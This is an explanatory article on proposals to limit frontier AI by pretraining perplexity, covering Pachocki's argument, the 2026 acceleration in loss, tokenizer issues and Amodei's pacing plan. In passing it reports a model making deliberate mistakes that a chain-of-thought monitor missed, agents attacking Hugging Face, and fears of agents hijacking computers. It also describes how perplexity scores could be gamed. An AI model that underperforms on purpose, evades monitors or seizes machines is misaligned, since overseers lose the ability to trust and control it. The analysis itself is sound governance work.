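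Engineers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss". Perplexity is its exponential, *e*^(log-perplexity). Lower values are better for both, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The values of −ln *p* are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03, so the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The token with probability 0.1 contributes nearly three-quarters of the sum of the −ln *p* values.

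The table converts the figures in Pachocki's post, assuming natural logarithms, which are standard in machine learning. The typical probability is 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
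| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

### The argument for a limit

Pachocki divides the making of a modern AI into two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Developers then use prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring out the base model's latent abilities. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining. GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. OpenAI gave its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, but groundbreaking results began only when it upgraded to the model that scored about 0.76.

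Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is his main reason for preferring a general measure to thresholds for particular dangers.

Pachocki also worries about speed, because better models can help discover better pretraining methods, which lead to still better models. He thinks an avalanche of such discoveries, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring as well, but probably not fast enough to keep up. He also expects models in the new range to be harder to audit and more aware of when people are testing them.

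Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has good reason to want a successor, given how many of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate mistakes a chain-of-thought monitor missed.

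This is a better argument for having a limit than for any particular number. If nobody can predict which abilities will appear at 0.70, nobody can be sure that 0.72 is safe. Mowshowitz reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that nobody had predicted where each ability would fall on OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz doubts that the mathematical results show as much as Pachocki suggests. Almost everything about AI models improves over time, so a lower score could have coincided with the results without explaining them.

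### The acceleration in 2026

Pachocki's figures drew attention partly because OpenAI's scores had begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

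The new rate comes from less than a year of data and may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that the change needs no unusual explanation because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 combined two years of ordinary research. The company could then improve quickly by using computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

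If they are right, progress should slow once the backlog of ideas and computing power runs out, giving companies more time to agree on a limit. But companies cannot count on a slowdown, because AI is contributing more and more to the research.

### Progress outside pretraining

Pachocki acknowledges four problems with perplexity:

- Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
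- The score does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

The limits are hard to space because the lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown. Suppose it is 0.60 on some text. A model at 0.80 is 0.20 above the minimum, and reaching 0.70 halves that distance. Halving it again takes a further improvement of only 0.05. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so the gaps between limits would probably have to shrink as models approach it.

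A more serious problem is that models also improve outside pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of that progress.

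In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would allow. The study used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent).

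If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. In two years, models held at the limit would still gain almost 14 points, more than the 12 points that separate GPT-5 from Claude Fable 5. The slowdown may be even smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would probably move researchers and computing power into later training, which might speed up progress there. Ivanov is unsure how well the estimate would hold then, but says that halving the rate would be better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

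### Comparing one company's scores with another's

OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that this had distorted the graph's shape, because developers now emphasise code more in training. The newest models might therefore have improved more at predicting code than at anything else. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters little, since the open models' scores on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. Mowshowitz also doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

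Another difficulty is that log-perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text of one million bytes equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 200,000 for each. If the first model's tokenizer divides the text into 250,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second model's tokenizer uses longer tokens and produces only 200,000, its log-perplexity is 1.00, so the second model looks much worse than the first.

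OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means longer tokens, so an uncorrected graph would understate progress after GPT-4. This could explain part of the similarity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though later training would still account for much of the difference in ability.

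Microsoft has shown that two companies can produce comparable scores. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a perplexity of 2.27. The comparison is direct because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data. Suleyman called that access a special case. For other companies, he suggested new test data and a different unit, bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the tokenizer example would score

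200,000 / (1,000,000 × ln 2) = 0.29 bits per byte.

A common unit would not stop a company from manipulating its score. Developers currently want low perplexity, but a developer close to an agreed limit would have a reason to make its model look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

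A developer could do this more subtly by making a model put 10 percent of its probability on nonsense tokens. The probability of each correct token would then fall from *p* to 0.9*p*, and log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model at 0.70 would score 0.805, only slightly better than Microsoft's. The developer could easily remove the nonsense before using the model, so an auditor would need to examine the model and its training, not just the reported score.

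### Support and replies

METR staff welcomed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the analysts who studied the acceleration, called perplexity a natural metric for limits and urged other companies to publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was less sure it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute would not restrict.

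Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, because the trend within each company would be informative even if outsiders could not yet compare the scores with OpenAI's. He thought securities law might keep Anthropic quiet until December 14, since it had just sold shares to the public, but Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work with other companies on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and thinks a complete system would need to mitigate them. He also emphasises that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

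Google's position is less clear. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. They are right, since a model can predict a common mistake very well. But their point is more relevant to whether people should trust a model's answers than to whether the model is powerful enough to need a limit.

### The November 30 post

Sam Altman backed Pachocki's proposal at once. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate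 adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

The post treats better monitoring as the main condition for passing the first threshold. It recommends using perplexity with other evaluations, and calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because an IQ score compares a person with other people, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Someone would have to establish separately how a system with a log-perplexity of 0.70 compares with people before using that figure to limit AI "relative to people".

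As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies stayed within it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot".

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It proposed an international authority that could inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. It also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. Unlike the earlier proposal, the 2026 one has a measure that companies already use, but it does not specify who would carry out inspections.

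That is a serious omission because a company can gain a lot by breaking the limit while its competitors respect it. OpenAI complains that it already makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". Companies are unlikely to keep accepting such disadvantages if they cannot check what the others are doing.

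### Amodei's plan for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more emphasis on verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. He says one reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. He was also alarmed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

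Amodei does not want to stop training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. They can learn far more from current models, so he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.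 Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains the last two. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait and would also set capability thresholds. If a model crossed one without matching improvements in safety, the company could not go ahead with training or deploying it. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

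OpenAI has suggested measuring perplexity without saying who would enforce the limit. Its plan could work well with Amodei's, which suggests an enforcer but no specific measure. Evaluators inside a company would have a good chance of noticing if the company had added nonsense to a model's predictions, and a published perplexity score would give them something definite to check.

How well the evaluators would work in practice is uncertain. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but reports that companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously.

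Anthropic has begun to slow down voluntarily by postponing the pretraining of its next model at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Others want much more, including Representative Greg Casar, who responded by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

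### Early AGI and the stage a limit would govern

A limit of 0.70 would be a poor definition of early AGI, though people might start to use it as one if companies agreed on it, especially since Pachocki describes perplexity as a possible shared benchmark for general intelligence. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores and very different abilities, so a company could probably reach AGI under some definitions just by improving its later training, without going below the limit. Another company's base model could fall below the limit before anyone had trained it to do useful work. The limit would instead identify models whose new abilities nobody can predict, which is a reasonable basis for extra precautions whether or not the models are AGI.

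A perplexity limit would mainly govern training. A developer can score saved copies of a model during pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit. Unlike Aguirre's approval before training, this test would use the model itself, but would still come before most of the model's possible uses. A model would probably find the score harder to manipulate than a test of its behaviour, because a base model is only predicting text.

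For internal deployment, Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the new range, and how to challenge their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses them. He sets no separate conditions for public release. Amodei's plan requires risk assessments when a company begins to train a new model or use it internally, and lets regulators block its training, internal use or release.

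Models that stayed within the limit would need safeguards too. A developer could stop pretraining at 0.71 and then use reinforcement learning to train the model to hack at an expert level. The base model's score would still be 0.71, so only a test of hacking ability would reveal the danger.
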